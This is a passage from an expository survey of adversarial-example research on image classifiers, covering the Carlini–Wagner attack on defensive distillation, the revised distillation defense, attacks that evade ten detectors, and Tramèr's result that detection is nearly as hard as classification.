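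At each step, the attack moves in a random direction that keeps its distance from the original image constant, then takes a small step toward the original. If the network still misclassifies the new image, the attack keeps it. Otherwise, it tries another direction. It adjusts the length of its steps as it goes. Next to a flat boundary, about half of the random sideways moves produce images that the network still misclassifies. If far fewer do, the moves are too long for the curve of the boundary, and the attack shortens them. The search ends when the steps toward the original have shrunk to almost nothing.

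The attack is slow. For ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, it needed about 1.2 million predictions per image, while a strong gradient-based attack needed 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradients. An attacker who only wants a change too small to notice can stop much earlier.

Brendel and colleagues ran the attack on ordinary and distilled networks and measured the squared size of the perturbations. The square roots of the medians give a typical change per pixel of 0.060 for the ordinary MNIST network and 0.065 for the distilled one, on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the typical change to each color value rose from 0.0024 to 0.0036. FGSM failed on both distilled networks.

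They called the perturbations for the two kinds of network fairly similar in size. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the attack needed perturbations about 50% larger against the distilled network. The practical benefit was still negligible, because a perturbation of 0.0036 is less than one level on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The Boundary Attack never uses the softmax probabilities, so saturation cannot have made these perturbations larger or smaller.

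### Why FGSM still failed

In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner reported that dividing the logits by T made L-BFGS work again against distilled networks, but that FGSM still failed for reasons they could not explain. They cited the July note by Papernot and McDaniel on this point, but that note does not include a test of the division.

Rounding cannot be the reason, because the division brings the logits back to a normal size. If a distilled network were just an ordinary network with its logits multiplied by 100, the division would restore the ordinary network and FGSM would fool it. So distillation must have changed something besides the scale. The failure of JSMA's logit version also suggests this.

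FGSM images made with a substitute network fooled the distilled networks. This rules out another explanation, that distilled networks resist changes of the size FGSM makes. Perturbations that fool them exist, but the distilled network's own gradient at the original image does not point to them.

The network's output may curve sharply near the image. Brendel and colleagues note that many robust training methods create a plateau with sharp edges around each image. If distillation does something similar, the gradient on the plateau gives little information about the slope beyond its edge. An attack that takes many small steps could change direction after leaving the plateau, but FGSM computes its direction only once. This is a guess, and no later study seems to have tested it on distilled networks.

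### Saturation without distillation

Other networks have had the same fault, sometimes by accident. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 network from 2019 whose gradient was zero for almost every color value, so PGD found few adversarial examples. When they divided the network's logits by a constant, PGD found many more. They also proposed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. It divides the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both gaps by 100, so the loss stays the same.

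Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced the effect deliberately in a language model that labels movie reviews as positive or negative. They lowered the temperature after training, which made the model almost certain of every answer but left its accuracy on ordinary reviews at 88.96%. Its accuracy under an attack that replaces individual words rose from 17.82% to 54.35%. Some adversarial training methods include a step that rescales gradients during training, and this step unintentionally made models overconfident in the same way. Most of the apparent robustness disappeared once the group corrected the temperature.

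Some of these text attacks use no gradients. They try different words and measure how the model's probabilities change, but when the softmax is saturated the probabilities barely change, so these attacks also lack a signal to follow. Raina and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the temperature in every robustness test. They also report that training at a higher temperature, without distillation, gave some real robustness to unseen attacks. The temperature in Papernot and colleagues' original defense may therefore have helped slightly on its own, although experiments on text cannot establish that for images.

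A single divisor such as T = 100 does not suit every image, because the gap between the logits varies. The attack loss that Yu and colleagues studied in 2025 divides each image's logits by the gap between the two largest, then multiplies them by a constant. An earlier version had set this constant to 1 by trial and error. Yu and colleagues derived a value that minimizes the rounding error. In their tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the resulting attack was stronger than attacks using the earlier losses, including Croce and Hein's.

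## The Carlini–Wagner attack on distilled networks and the revised defense

Dividing the logits by T can repair an attack, but the attacker must already know that the softmax is causing it to fail. In August 2016, a month after their first attack on distilled networks, Carlini and Wagner released a more general method that works directly on the logits instead of the softmax output. It succeeded against distilled networks every time. In 2017 the defense's creators responded with a revised version that no longer used a high temperature.

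### Seven ways to measure failure

Like L-BFGS, the attack replaces the condition on the label with a penalty. Carlini and Wagner used a function f that is positive while the attack is failing and drops to zero or below once it succeeds. The problem becomes

minimize ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here the constant c multiplies the loss, whereas in Szegedy and colleagues' version it multiplied the distance, so raising c has the opposite effect.

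Many functions can serve as f. The August version of the paper compares seven of them on 1,000 random instances, counting any wrong class as a success. In the table, p is the probability of the correct class and z is its logit, while p′ and z′ are the highest probability and logit among the other classes. Softplus(a) means log(1 + eᵃ), a smooth version of max(a, 0).

| Loss f | Average L2 distance | Success rate |
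|---|---|---|
| log p + 1 (cross-entropy) | 2.03 | 100% |
| max(p − p′, 0) | 1.34 | 78% |
| softplus(p − p′) − log 2 | 1.33 | 53% |
| max(p − 0.5, 0) | 1.58 | 73% |
| −log(2 − 2p) | 1.11 | 100% |
| max(z − z′, 0) | 1.11 | 100% |
| softplus(z − z′) − log 2 | 1.13 | 100% |

Earlier attacks usually used cross-entropy as the loss, which put the adversarial images over 80% further from the originals than the best losses did. Carlini and Wagner explain that log p has no lower limit, so the search can keep reducing the loss after the label has changed by moving even further away. It ends at images that the network misclassifies very confidently but that lie far from the original. The loss max(z − z′, 0) reaches zero as soon as another class scores highest, and from then on only the distance matters.

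Another disadvantage of cross-entropy is that its slope is largest after the attack has already succeeded. In a two-class network, when an image's correct logit leads by 5, the slope of log p with respect to this lead is 0.007, so the loss hardly pushes the image toward the boundary. Once the image has crossed over and the correct logit trails by 5, the slope is 0.993. The logit loss, by contrast, has a slope of 1 before the boundary and 0 after it. This argument is about pushing an image away from its correct class. It applies less well to the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, who minimized the cross-entropy of a chosen target class, because that loss cannot fall below zero.

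The losses that use plain probabilities failed on 22% to 47% of the instances, probably because even an ordinary network is often so confident that these probabilities barely change near the original image.

The loss −log(2 − 2p) also uses the softmax, yet it did as well as the logit losses. With two classes, it is algebraically equal to softplus(z − z′) − log 2, so the two differ only in how a computer evaluates them. In a distilled network, p often rounds to exactly 1, and the first formula then takes the logarithm of zero. Subtracting one logit from another avoids this. If distillation multiplies every logit by 100, the logit loss and its gradient also grow by a factor of 100, and dividing c by 100 restores the original problem.

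### Keeping the pixels valid and choosing c

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. An attack can clip them after every step, but this works badly with optimizers that use momentum, because clipping changes the position their next step builds on. Alternatively, the attack can clip only the copy of the image that it passes to f, but a pixel that has drifted well past 1 then has a gradient of zero and may never return to the valid range.

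Carlini and Wagner avoided both problems with a change of variables. They wrote each pixel of the new image as

½ · (tanh(w) + 1)

and let the search adjust w, which can be any number. A w of 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, a w of 2 gives 0.98 and a w of −2 gives 0.02. No value of w can produce an invalid pixel, so any optimizer will do. They chose Adam, which found solutions as good as plain gradient descent's almost ten times faster. How the attack handled the limits mattered less than the loss. With max(z − z′, 0), the average distance was 1.11 with the change of variables and 1.27 with clipping after every step.

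Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 1,000,000 with one of the probability losses. Below 1 the attack rarely succeeded, and between 1 and 100 the exact value made little difference. Above 100 the first steps moved quickly toward whichever wrong label was easiest to reach, regardless of the distance, and the results got worse. The smallest c that works is usually a good choice. It gave a distance within 5% of the best one in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%.

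The attack finds this value by binary search, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. In the comparison of losses, each search tried 20 values of c and took 10,000 steps for each, or 200,000 gradients per image. FGSM needs only one. The extra computation would matter to few attackers, since even the slowest attack took no more than a few minutes per image, but such differences in computation make attacks harder to compare. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, therefore gives each the same maximum number of queries to the model.

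The attack also addresses two smaller problems. Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, so the attack also starts from random points near the original image, which reduced the average distance between the original and adversarial images by 12%. Image files store only 256 brightness levels, so rounding can undo a very small perturbation. The attack therefore rounds its result and, if the perturbation no longer works, changes single pixels until the network misclassifies the image again.

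### Confidence, and the versions for L0 and L∞

The finished attack aims at a target class t and uses the loss

f(x′) = max( highest zᵢ(x′) among classes i ≠ t − zₜ(x′), −κ )

The parameter κ (kappa) sets how confidently the network must misclassify the input. The loss keeps falling until the target's logit leads the highest of the others by κ, so κ = 0 requires only a tie, while κ = 20 requires a lead of 20. The main experiments used κ = 0 because it gives the smallest perturbations.

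The Carlini–Wagner L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly, because the number of changed pixels has no useful gradient to follow. After each run, it multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient at that pixel to estimate how much the change contributed. It then fixes the pixel that contributed least at its original value and starts the next run from the previous solution. JSMA instead starts with an empty set of pixels to change and adds to it, never removing any. On an ordinary MNIST network, the L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, while the two versions of JSMA changed 45 and 56.

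The L∞ norm causes a different difficulty because it depends only on the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the gradient penalizes only the first. The search reduces it, the other pixel becomes the largest, and the two can alternate without end. The L∞ version instead penalizes every change above a threshold τ:

minimize c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(δᵢ − τ, 0)

The threshold starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below the threshold, the attack multiplies it by 0.9 and continues from the current solution. The attack stops when it can't get every change below the threshold. On ImageNet, this version could give a photograph any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

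### Results on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at T = 100, using their own architecture. All three attacks succeeded on 100% of the images. The table compares the average perturbations for a random target class, with figures from the paper's final version (March 2017).

| Dataset and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
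| MNIST, L0 | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner reported that the L0 and L2 attacks did slightly worse on distilled networks than on ordinary ones and the L∞ attack about equally well, and concluded that distillation had added "almost no value". The comparison fits their MNIST results but not their CIFAR-10 results in L2 and L∞. In the August version, which tested distillation only on MNIST, they had acknowledged that distillation added some security, with perturbations 20% larger in L2, 40% larger in L0 and more than twice as large in L∞.

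"Almost no value" is a fair verdict on the security distillation provides, but it is too strong as a description of the measurements. Spread evenly over the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 distance of 0.60 for the distilled network changes each value by about 2.8 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, and a distance of 0.33 for the ordinary network changes it by about 1.5. Both changes are very hard to see, so distillation does not hinder an attacker who only wants to go unnoticed. (On MNIST, an L∞ change of 0.18 is 46 levels and may well be visible on a black background, but so may the 0.16 that the ordinary network requires.) Distillation would look more effective in a test with a fixed limit. At an L2 limit of 0.45, for instance, most targeted attacks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network would probably succeed and many on the distilled one would fail.

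The increase on CIFAR-10 is unlikely to be a fluke. *EAD* (2017) reports that when the L2 attack was rerun, the average distance was 0.392 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 0.614 for one distilled at T = 100. Brendel and colleagues' gradient-free attack also needed perturbations about 50% larger for a distilled network.

The results of the two sets of experiments differ more on temperature. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and average L2 distance. JSMA's success rate had fallen steeply over the same range, so they took this as clear evidence that a higher temperature makes older attacks fail without making the network more robust.

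*EAD* also covers CIFAR-10, where the average distance rose from 0.358 at T = 1 to 0.534 at T = 20 and 0.614 at T = 100. The correlation between temperature and distance over the eleven temperatures tested is about 0.85. On MNIST, the distances varied between 1.94 and 2.30 without a steady trend. So a high temperature seems to make the network slightly harder to fool on CIFAR-10, but by far less than JSMA's failure had suggested.

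*EAD* introduces an attack that adds a penalty on the L1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all the changes) to the Carlini–Wagner objective. At each step, it resets any pixel that has moved less than a small threshold to its original value. The attack also succeeded against distilled networks at every temperature. *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes another attack that succeeded almost 100% of the time and kept the largest change to any pixel much smaller than the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack did.

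With the new loss, the older L-BFGS attack no longer failed on distilled networks. FGSM remained the exception, since dividing the logits by T had not helped it, and a measurement in the August paper may explain why. The direction that FGSM chooses was often ten standard deviations better than a random direction on ordinary networks, but only one standard deviation better on distilled networks, where the attack's single step will therefore usually miss.

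### Transfer from an ordinary network

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defense without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples for an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on a distilled one. Papernot and colleagues had already fooled distilled networks using a substitute model, but Carlini and Wagner used the confidence parameter κ to control how well the examples transferred.

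At κ = 0, an adversarial example lies just across the boundary between two classes. Another network's boundary is slightly different, so the same image may fall on the correct side. A higher κ moves the image deeper into the wrong class, which makes the other network more likely to misclassify it too. As a baseline, Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary networks on separate halves of the MNIST training data. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. Transfer to a distilled network required κ = 40 to reach the same rate.

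In the *EAD* rerun with a random target class, 1.1% of the examples fooled the distilled network at κ = 0 and 44.4% did at κ = 20. The rate peaked at 87.4% at κ = 40 and then fell, possibly because the optimizer often fails to reach higher confidence. At the peak, the average L2 distance was about 5, more than twice what a direct attack needs. In their MNIST experiments, Papernot and McDaniel saw that perturbations larger than 5 begin to alter the digit itself, erasing part of it or adding a faint outline of another. Some of the examples at κ = 40 may therefore not be fair tests.

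Adversarial examples transfer to a distilled network much more easily when the attacker will accept the easiest wrong class than when the attacker needs a particular one. With the easiest class, 98.7% of the examples transferred at κ = 25, with an average L2 distance of 2.7.

κ also matters when interpreting later claims for the defense. *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024) credits defensive distillation with a 90% success rate against the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack and 71% across all the attacks it covers. The test began with only 100 original samples and passed pre-made adversarial images to the distilled network. If the attack had made those images for a different network at a low κ, most of them could have failed even without a defense. The direct attacks of 2016 and 2017 are much stronger evidence about the defense.

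Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing a defense apply a strong attack directly to the defended model and show that high-confidence examples from an undefended model don't transfer to it. They thought defenses should focus on resisting the L2 attack, because a defense that stops it would stop their other attacks. *EAD* casts doubt on relying on one norm. Its examples had a smaller L1 distance but a larger L2 distance than the Carlini–Wagner examples, and they fooled the undefended networks just as reliably. The Carlini–Wagner attack is still in regular use. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026), which tests networks trained on small synthetic datasets, includes it among six widely used attacks.

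### A revised defense without the temperature

In "Extending Defensive Distillation", Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could evade the original defense by using a substitute network or the Carlini–Wagner attack. Their revision still trains two networks of the same basic design, one after the other, and still doesn't require the defender to generate adversarial examples. But the temperature stays at 1 throughout, and the second network learns how uncertain the first network was instead of how similar the wrong classes are to the right one.

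The measure of uncertainty comes from dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the first network on the images and their hard labels, with dropout.
2. Leave dropout on and run every training image through the network N times. Each run switches off different neurons, so the logits vary.
3. Compute the uncertainty σ(x) for each image from the spread of its logits.
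4. Give each image a new label that divides the probability between its correct class and an extra "outlier" class.
5. Train the second network, which has one more output than the first, on these labels.

If zⱼᵐ is the logit of class j in run m and z̄ⱼ is its average over all runs, the uncertainty is

σ(x) = (1/N) · Σₘ Σⱼ (zⱼᵐ − z̄ⱼ)²

The outlier class receives the probability α · σ(x)/σₘₐₓ, where σ(x) is the image's uncertainty and σₘₐₓ is the highest uncertainty of any training image. The correct class gets the rest, and every other class gets zero. Papernot and McDaniel set α to 0.9. An image with a third of the highest uncertainty is then labeled 30% outlier and 70% correct class. The most uncertain image is labeled 90% outlier, so the network learns to reject it. If α is 1 or more, the network rejects too many normal images.

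The idea of an outlier class came from earlier work, including *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), which Papernot and McDaniel co-wrote. In that version, the network learned the extra class from adversarial examples. The revised defense instead relies on adversarial images resembling the images that made the first network uncertain.

Papernot and McDaniel expected the outlier class to help mainly against large perturbations. For small ones, they added a term to the training loss that resembles the Carlini–Wagner loss and compares the correct class's logit with the highest logit among the other real classes. Its purpose is presumably to keep the correct class well ahead. (The printed formula would not do this with the settings they used, so it probably contains a sign error.)

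### Tests of the revision

The revised defense was tested only on MNIST. The second network classified 97.28% of the normal test images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, so it made about 70% more errors. It wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of normal images.

The tests used a fast gradient attack related to FGSM, JSMA, and an optimization attack modeled on Carlini and Wagner's but using the AdaDelta optimizer. These attacks fooled an undefended network 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of the time, respectively. The revised network recovered the correct label or chose the outlier class for a large share of the fast gradient and JSMA examples when the L2 norm of the perturbation was below 4. Its performance declined as the perturbations grew.

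The optimization attack still evaded the defense when its κ was between 2 and 2.5, a range that Papernot and McDaniel called an "evasion window". Even a narrow window is a serious weakness because an attacker can choose κ freely. The fast gradient results are also less reassuring than they look, because this attack only pushed an image away from its correct label and could end in the outlier class, which is useless to an attacker. The other two attacks always aimed at a real class.

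To check for gradient masking, Papernot and McDaniel made adversarial examples on substitute networks with the same architecture and training data, some defended and some not. These examples fooled the revised network about as often as direct attacks did, and the network was somewhat more likely to flag them as outliers. Against the original defense, examples from a substitute had fooled the network far more often than direct attacks. The similar success rates are reasonable evidence that the revised defense masks gradients less, but they do not rule out a stronger attack that would work both directly and through a substitute.

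Papernot and McDaniel described their evaluation as preliminary. They justified using MNIST by arguing that adversarial examples transfer especially well between MNIST networks, which makes black-box attacks hard to stop. But MNIST is a weak basis for broader claims. Carlini and Wagner used their attack on detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and warned there against testing on MNIST alone, because its security properties seem to differ from those of CIFAR-10.

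Nobody appears to have published an attack on the revised defense or an independent test of it. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) mentions it as a fix for the original's numerical problems, and *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) summarizes Papernot and McDaniel's own findings. The evasion window they found is therefore still the best evidence of how the defense would fare against a determined attacker.

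## Ten detectors of adversarial examples

Papernot and McDaniel's outlier class was part of a wider change of approach. By late 2016, most defenses that tried to give adversarial examples their correct labels had failed, so researchers turned to detecting and rejecting them, which looked easier. A detector only has to recognize that something is wrong with an altered picture of a cat, not that it still shows a cat. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) notes that detection also has practical advantages, since the defender usually doesn't need to retrain the classifier and can pass suspicious inputs to an expert.

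Researchers also had a theoretical reason for optimism. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and researchers often picture this part as a thin, curved surface called the data manifold. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues reasoned in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) that a perturbation that doesn't change what an image shows must push the image off this surface. If so, adversarial examples should differ measurably from natural images, whichever attack produced them.

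Carlini and Wagner tested this assumption in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, which covers ten methods from the first seven papers on detection. They evaded all ten, though one method made their attack noticeably harder.

### Four ideas for detection

Three of the methods learn the difference between natural and adversarial images from examples. Grosse and colleagues gave the classifier an extra class for adversarial images. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell the two kinds apart, and Metzen and colleagues attached such a network to the classifier's inner layers.

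Another three detectors use principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, starting with those along which the training images vary most. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that the last patterns have larger weights in adversarial digits than in natural ones. Li and Li applied PCA to the values inside the network. Bhagoji and colleagues gave the classifier only the first patterns, so that an attacker could not exploit the rest.

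Two methods are statistical tests. Grosse and colleagues compared a whole set of images with a set of natural ones, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. Feinman and colleagues used the output of the network's last hidden layer to estimate how close a single image lies to the training images of its predicted class. An image in a low-density region, where few of those training images are nearby, counts as suspicious.

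The remaining two methods check whether the label changes when the image or the network is altered. Li and Li blurred the image by averaging every 3-by-3 block of pixels. Feinman and colleagues left dropout on after training, which makes the network's outputs vary from run to run, and expected them to vary more for adversarial images than for natural ones.

### Measuring uncertainty with dropout

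To measure this variation, the detector runs the same image through the network L times. If Fᵣ(x) is the list of class probabilities from run r, the uncertainty is

U(x) = (1/L) · Σᵣ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) · Σᵣ Fᵣ(x)‖²

This is the variance of the probabilities, added up over the classes. If every run gives the same answer, U is zero. With two classes and two runs, answers of 90%/10% and 70%/30% give U = 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02. Carlini and Wagner used 0.02 as the threshold on MNIST, where the detector caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples and wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of natural images.

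Feinman and colleagues combined uncertainty and density in one detector. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random adversarial image than to a random ordinary one (50% is guessing). Its AUC was 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10, even though they had included noisy images among the ordinary ones to make the task harder.

In their tests on CIFAR-10, when an iterative attack stopped as soon as the label changed, the network's uncertainty was higher than for the original image in 83.4% of cases. When the attack continued well past the decision boundary, that figure fell to 4.0%. An attacker could therefore make the network look certain by pushing the image deeper into the wrong class. The density estimate still caught most of these images, but none of the attacks in the study tried to evade the detector.

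### Three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner tested the methods against attackers with different knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker relies on transfer from a substitute trained on other data.

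A detector that misses zero-knowledge attacks has already failed. One that withstands a perfect-knowledge attacker will also withstand a limited-knowledge attacker, because the perfect-knowledge attacker can do everything the limited-knowledge attacker can.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, in its first version (May 2017), counted an attack as successful only if it reduced the detector to guessing, even if the defender was willing to reject half of all natural images. This standard was demanding because, in practice, a defender would probably need to reject well under 1% of natural images, and an attacker might be satisfied with far fewer successes.

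### Attacking the classifier and detector together

A perfect-knowledge attacker has to find an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. For a detector that is a separate network, Carlini and Wagner merged the two into one function G with an extra output. The ordinary classes keep their logits Zᵢ, and the extra class gets

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ Zᵢ(x)

where n is the number of ordinary classes and D(x) is the detector's logit, which is positive when it flags the image. Suppose the highest ordinary logit is 10. If D is 0.2, the extra class scores 12 and wins. If D is −0.2, it scores 8 and loses. An image for which the attacker's target class wins in G has therefore fooled both networks, and the attacker can run the Carlini–Wagner attack on G as if it were an ordinary classifier. (The formula assumes that the highest logit is positive.)

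They kept G mostly linear because no single value of the attack's constant c works well if the loss varies by several orders of magnitude during the search.

The table shows how much the defense increased the average L2 distance between the original image and the perfect-knowledge attacker's adversarial example. The MNIST percentages are calculated from the distances in the published version.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
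|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 10% | under 5% |
| Separate detector network | 13% | under 5% |
| Detector network on inner layers | not tested | 34% |
| PCA on pixels | none | none |
| Classifier limited to first patterns | none | not tested |
| PCA on inner layers | none | none |
| Comparison of sets of images | none | none |
| Density estimate | 86% | none |
| Dropout uncertainty | 80% | about 400% |
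| Blurring | none | none |

### Detector networks and blurring

The detector networks did well against attacks that didn't take them into account, at least on MNIST. The version with an extra class caught 98.5% of ordinary Carlini–Wagner examples. Once the attack targeted the defended network, it succeeded every time, and the average distance from the original image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. The limited-knowledge attacker succeeded 98% of the time, at almost the same distance as against an undefended network.

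On CIFAR-10, the detector on the inner layers caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples. It caught only 81% of Carlini–Wagner examples while rejecting 28% of natural images, even though the attack had not been adapted to evade it.

Blurring images by averaging blocks of pixels removed 80% of the adversarial examples that lay just across the decision boundary. But this blur is equivalent to a fixed layer at the start of the network. When Carlini and Wagner ran their attack through that layer as well, the distance between the original images and the adversarial examples did not increase.

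### Why success on MNIST did not carry over

Hendrycks and Gimpel's PCA result depended on how MNIST was made. Its digits are surrounded by a black border, and the top two rows of pixels are entirely black in 99.9% of the images. The last PCA patterns therefore describe almost nothing except the border. Attacks tend to make border pixels slightly gray, which gives these patterns unusually large weights. CIFAR-10 has no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between its normal and adversarial images. Even on MNIST, an attacker can avoid detection by leaving the weights of the last patterns unchanged.

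The density estimate worked on MNIST for a better reason, since it resembles a nearest-neighbor classifier built on the network's features. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner made an ordinary adversarial example, then continued the search with an added penalty that fell to zero once the image's density exceeded the training images' median. The average distance from the original image rose to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice the changes. They needed no special attack on CIFAR-10, because the adversarial image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time.

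This last finding seems to contradict Feinman and colleagues, who reported that 92.4% of their Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 had a lower density than the originals. Perturbation size may explain much of the difference. Feinman and colleagues used the L0 attack, which produced an average L2 distance of 2.70, while Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed only about 0.17 on their undefended network. The two groups also used different networks.

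### The detector that came closest

Dropout uncertainty was the exception to the pattern, catching 95% of the ordinary Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 but only 75% on MNIST. The first informed attack, which added U(x) to the merged function G, also failed, as the detector still caught 60% of its images.

Carlini and Wagner traced this failure to their own loss function. U(x) depends on the softmax probabilities, which vary too much in size for any single constant c to work throughout the search. They dropped U(x) from the loss and instead optimized for agreement between runs, which makes U(x) small. They fixed K random choices of neurons to switch off, which gave K ordinary networks, and minimized the sum of the networks' losses. An image that all K networks assign to the target class will probably get the same label under other random choices too.

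This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On MNIST, the average distance rose to 3.68, close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose to 1.1, about five times the distance for an undefended network, though the increase reported in the May 2017 version was only 95%. A distance of 1.1 spread evenly over the image changes each color value by about 5 of the 255 brightness levels, and Carlini and Wagner judged the changes imperceptible.

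A plausible explanation for the extra distance is that an image that must fool the network under any random choice of neurons has to transfer between slightly different networks, and on CIFAR-10 transferable examples require about four times the usual distance. An attacker who knew the parameters therefore had little advantage over one with limited knowledge. Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one they had not completely broken and considered randomness the most promising direction for further work.

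### When one combined loss is not enough

The failed attack on dropout shows that a detector can survive an informed attack simply because the attacker chose a poor loss. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem in later detectors. The designers of these detectors had often tested them by minimizing a weighted sum, the classifier's loss plus λ times the detector's score. The search can then keep lowering the detector's score long after the detector accepts the image, while the classifier still gives the correct label. The paper calls this "perturbation waste". The best λ may also change during the search, in which case no fixed value works.

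Their attack instead improves one goal at a time. Each step follows the classifier's gradient if the classifier doesn't yet give the target label, and the detector's gradient otherwise. To avoid undoing earlier progress, the attack removes from each step the part that lies along the other gradient. For example, if the classifier's gradient is (3, 4) and the detector's is (1, 0), a step for the classifier uses (0, 4), which leaves the detector's score unchanged to a first approximation.

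Bryniarski and colleagues broke four detectors from leading conferences in this way. Accuracy fell to 0%, and each detector did worse than guessing. One of them plants weaknesses in the classifier as bait and looks for attacks that use them. Its designers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. At the same perturbation limit, the new attack succeeded every time with the detector set to reject 5% of natural images.

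### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

These attacks broke detectors one by one. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a general result that explains why strong claims for detectors deserve suspicion. A detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Anyone with such a detector can turn it into a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance ε/2.

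Given a possibly altered image x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and return the label of x′.

Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search in step 2 must have a solution, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different image, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector accepts it and is robust at that distance, so the image's label must be correct.

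The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The argument holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the usual norms.

Step 2 makes the resulting classifier impractical, although its construction is explicit. The detector is usually a neural network, and no known method can reliably search every image near x̂ in a reasonable time.

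Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if any other image within ε/2 gets a different label. It is also inefficient, and its accuracy on unaltered images may fall to the classifier's robust accuracy. Letting a model reject inputs can therefore double the distance at which it is robust but, if we ignore the computation required, cannot do much more.

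### Checking the claims of detectors

The theorem lets researchers compare detectors with classifiers, whose limits they know much better. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known one, although none of the papers claimed this.

*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* tested its detector with adaptive attacks. On CIFAR-10, at an L2 limit of 4, the classifier made 5% errors on clean images, and the detector rejected up to 20% of clean images and missed up to 19% of attacks. Even if these failures never overlap, at least 56% of images avoid all three. The theorem then gives a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a limit of 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%. On MNIST, the same detector's perturbation limit was larger than the average distance from a digit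 to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could have swapped one digit for another.

This comparison does not prove that a detector is broken, because unlimited computation when the model runs might make much more robust classifiers possible. Tramèr doubts that it would, because the evidence suggests that classifiers lack training data rather than computing power. Adversarially trained networks can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but they do much worse on new ones. The theorem's construction needs no additional data, so a strong detector would mean that the available data is already enough to build a much more robust classifier.

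Defenses with mathematical guarantees closely match the predicted factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at an L∞ limit of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at twice that limit, 8/255.

Whether an efficient version of the construction exists remains open. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proved an efficient equivalence between detection and correction for a different setting, in which the defender may use fresh data to correct the model's answer. The defender builds a detector by comparing the original answer with the corrected one and raising an alarm if they differ. However, the corrected model may reject inputs, so the result does not provide an efficient classifier that always answers. The comparison also fails for generative models, where two different answers can both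 be right. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task in which, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, correction is possible but detection is not.

### Detectors in 2026

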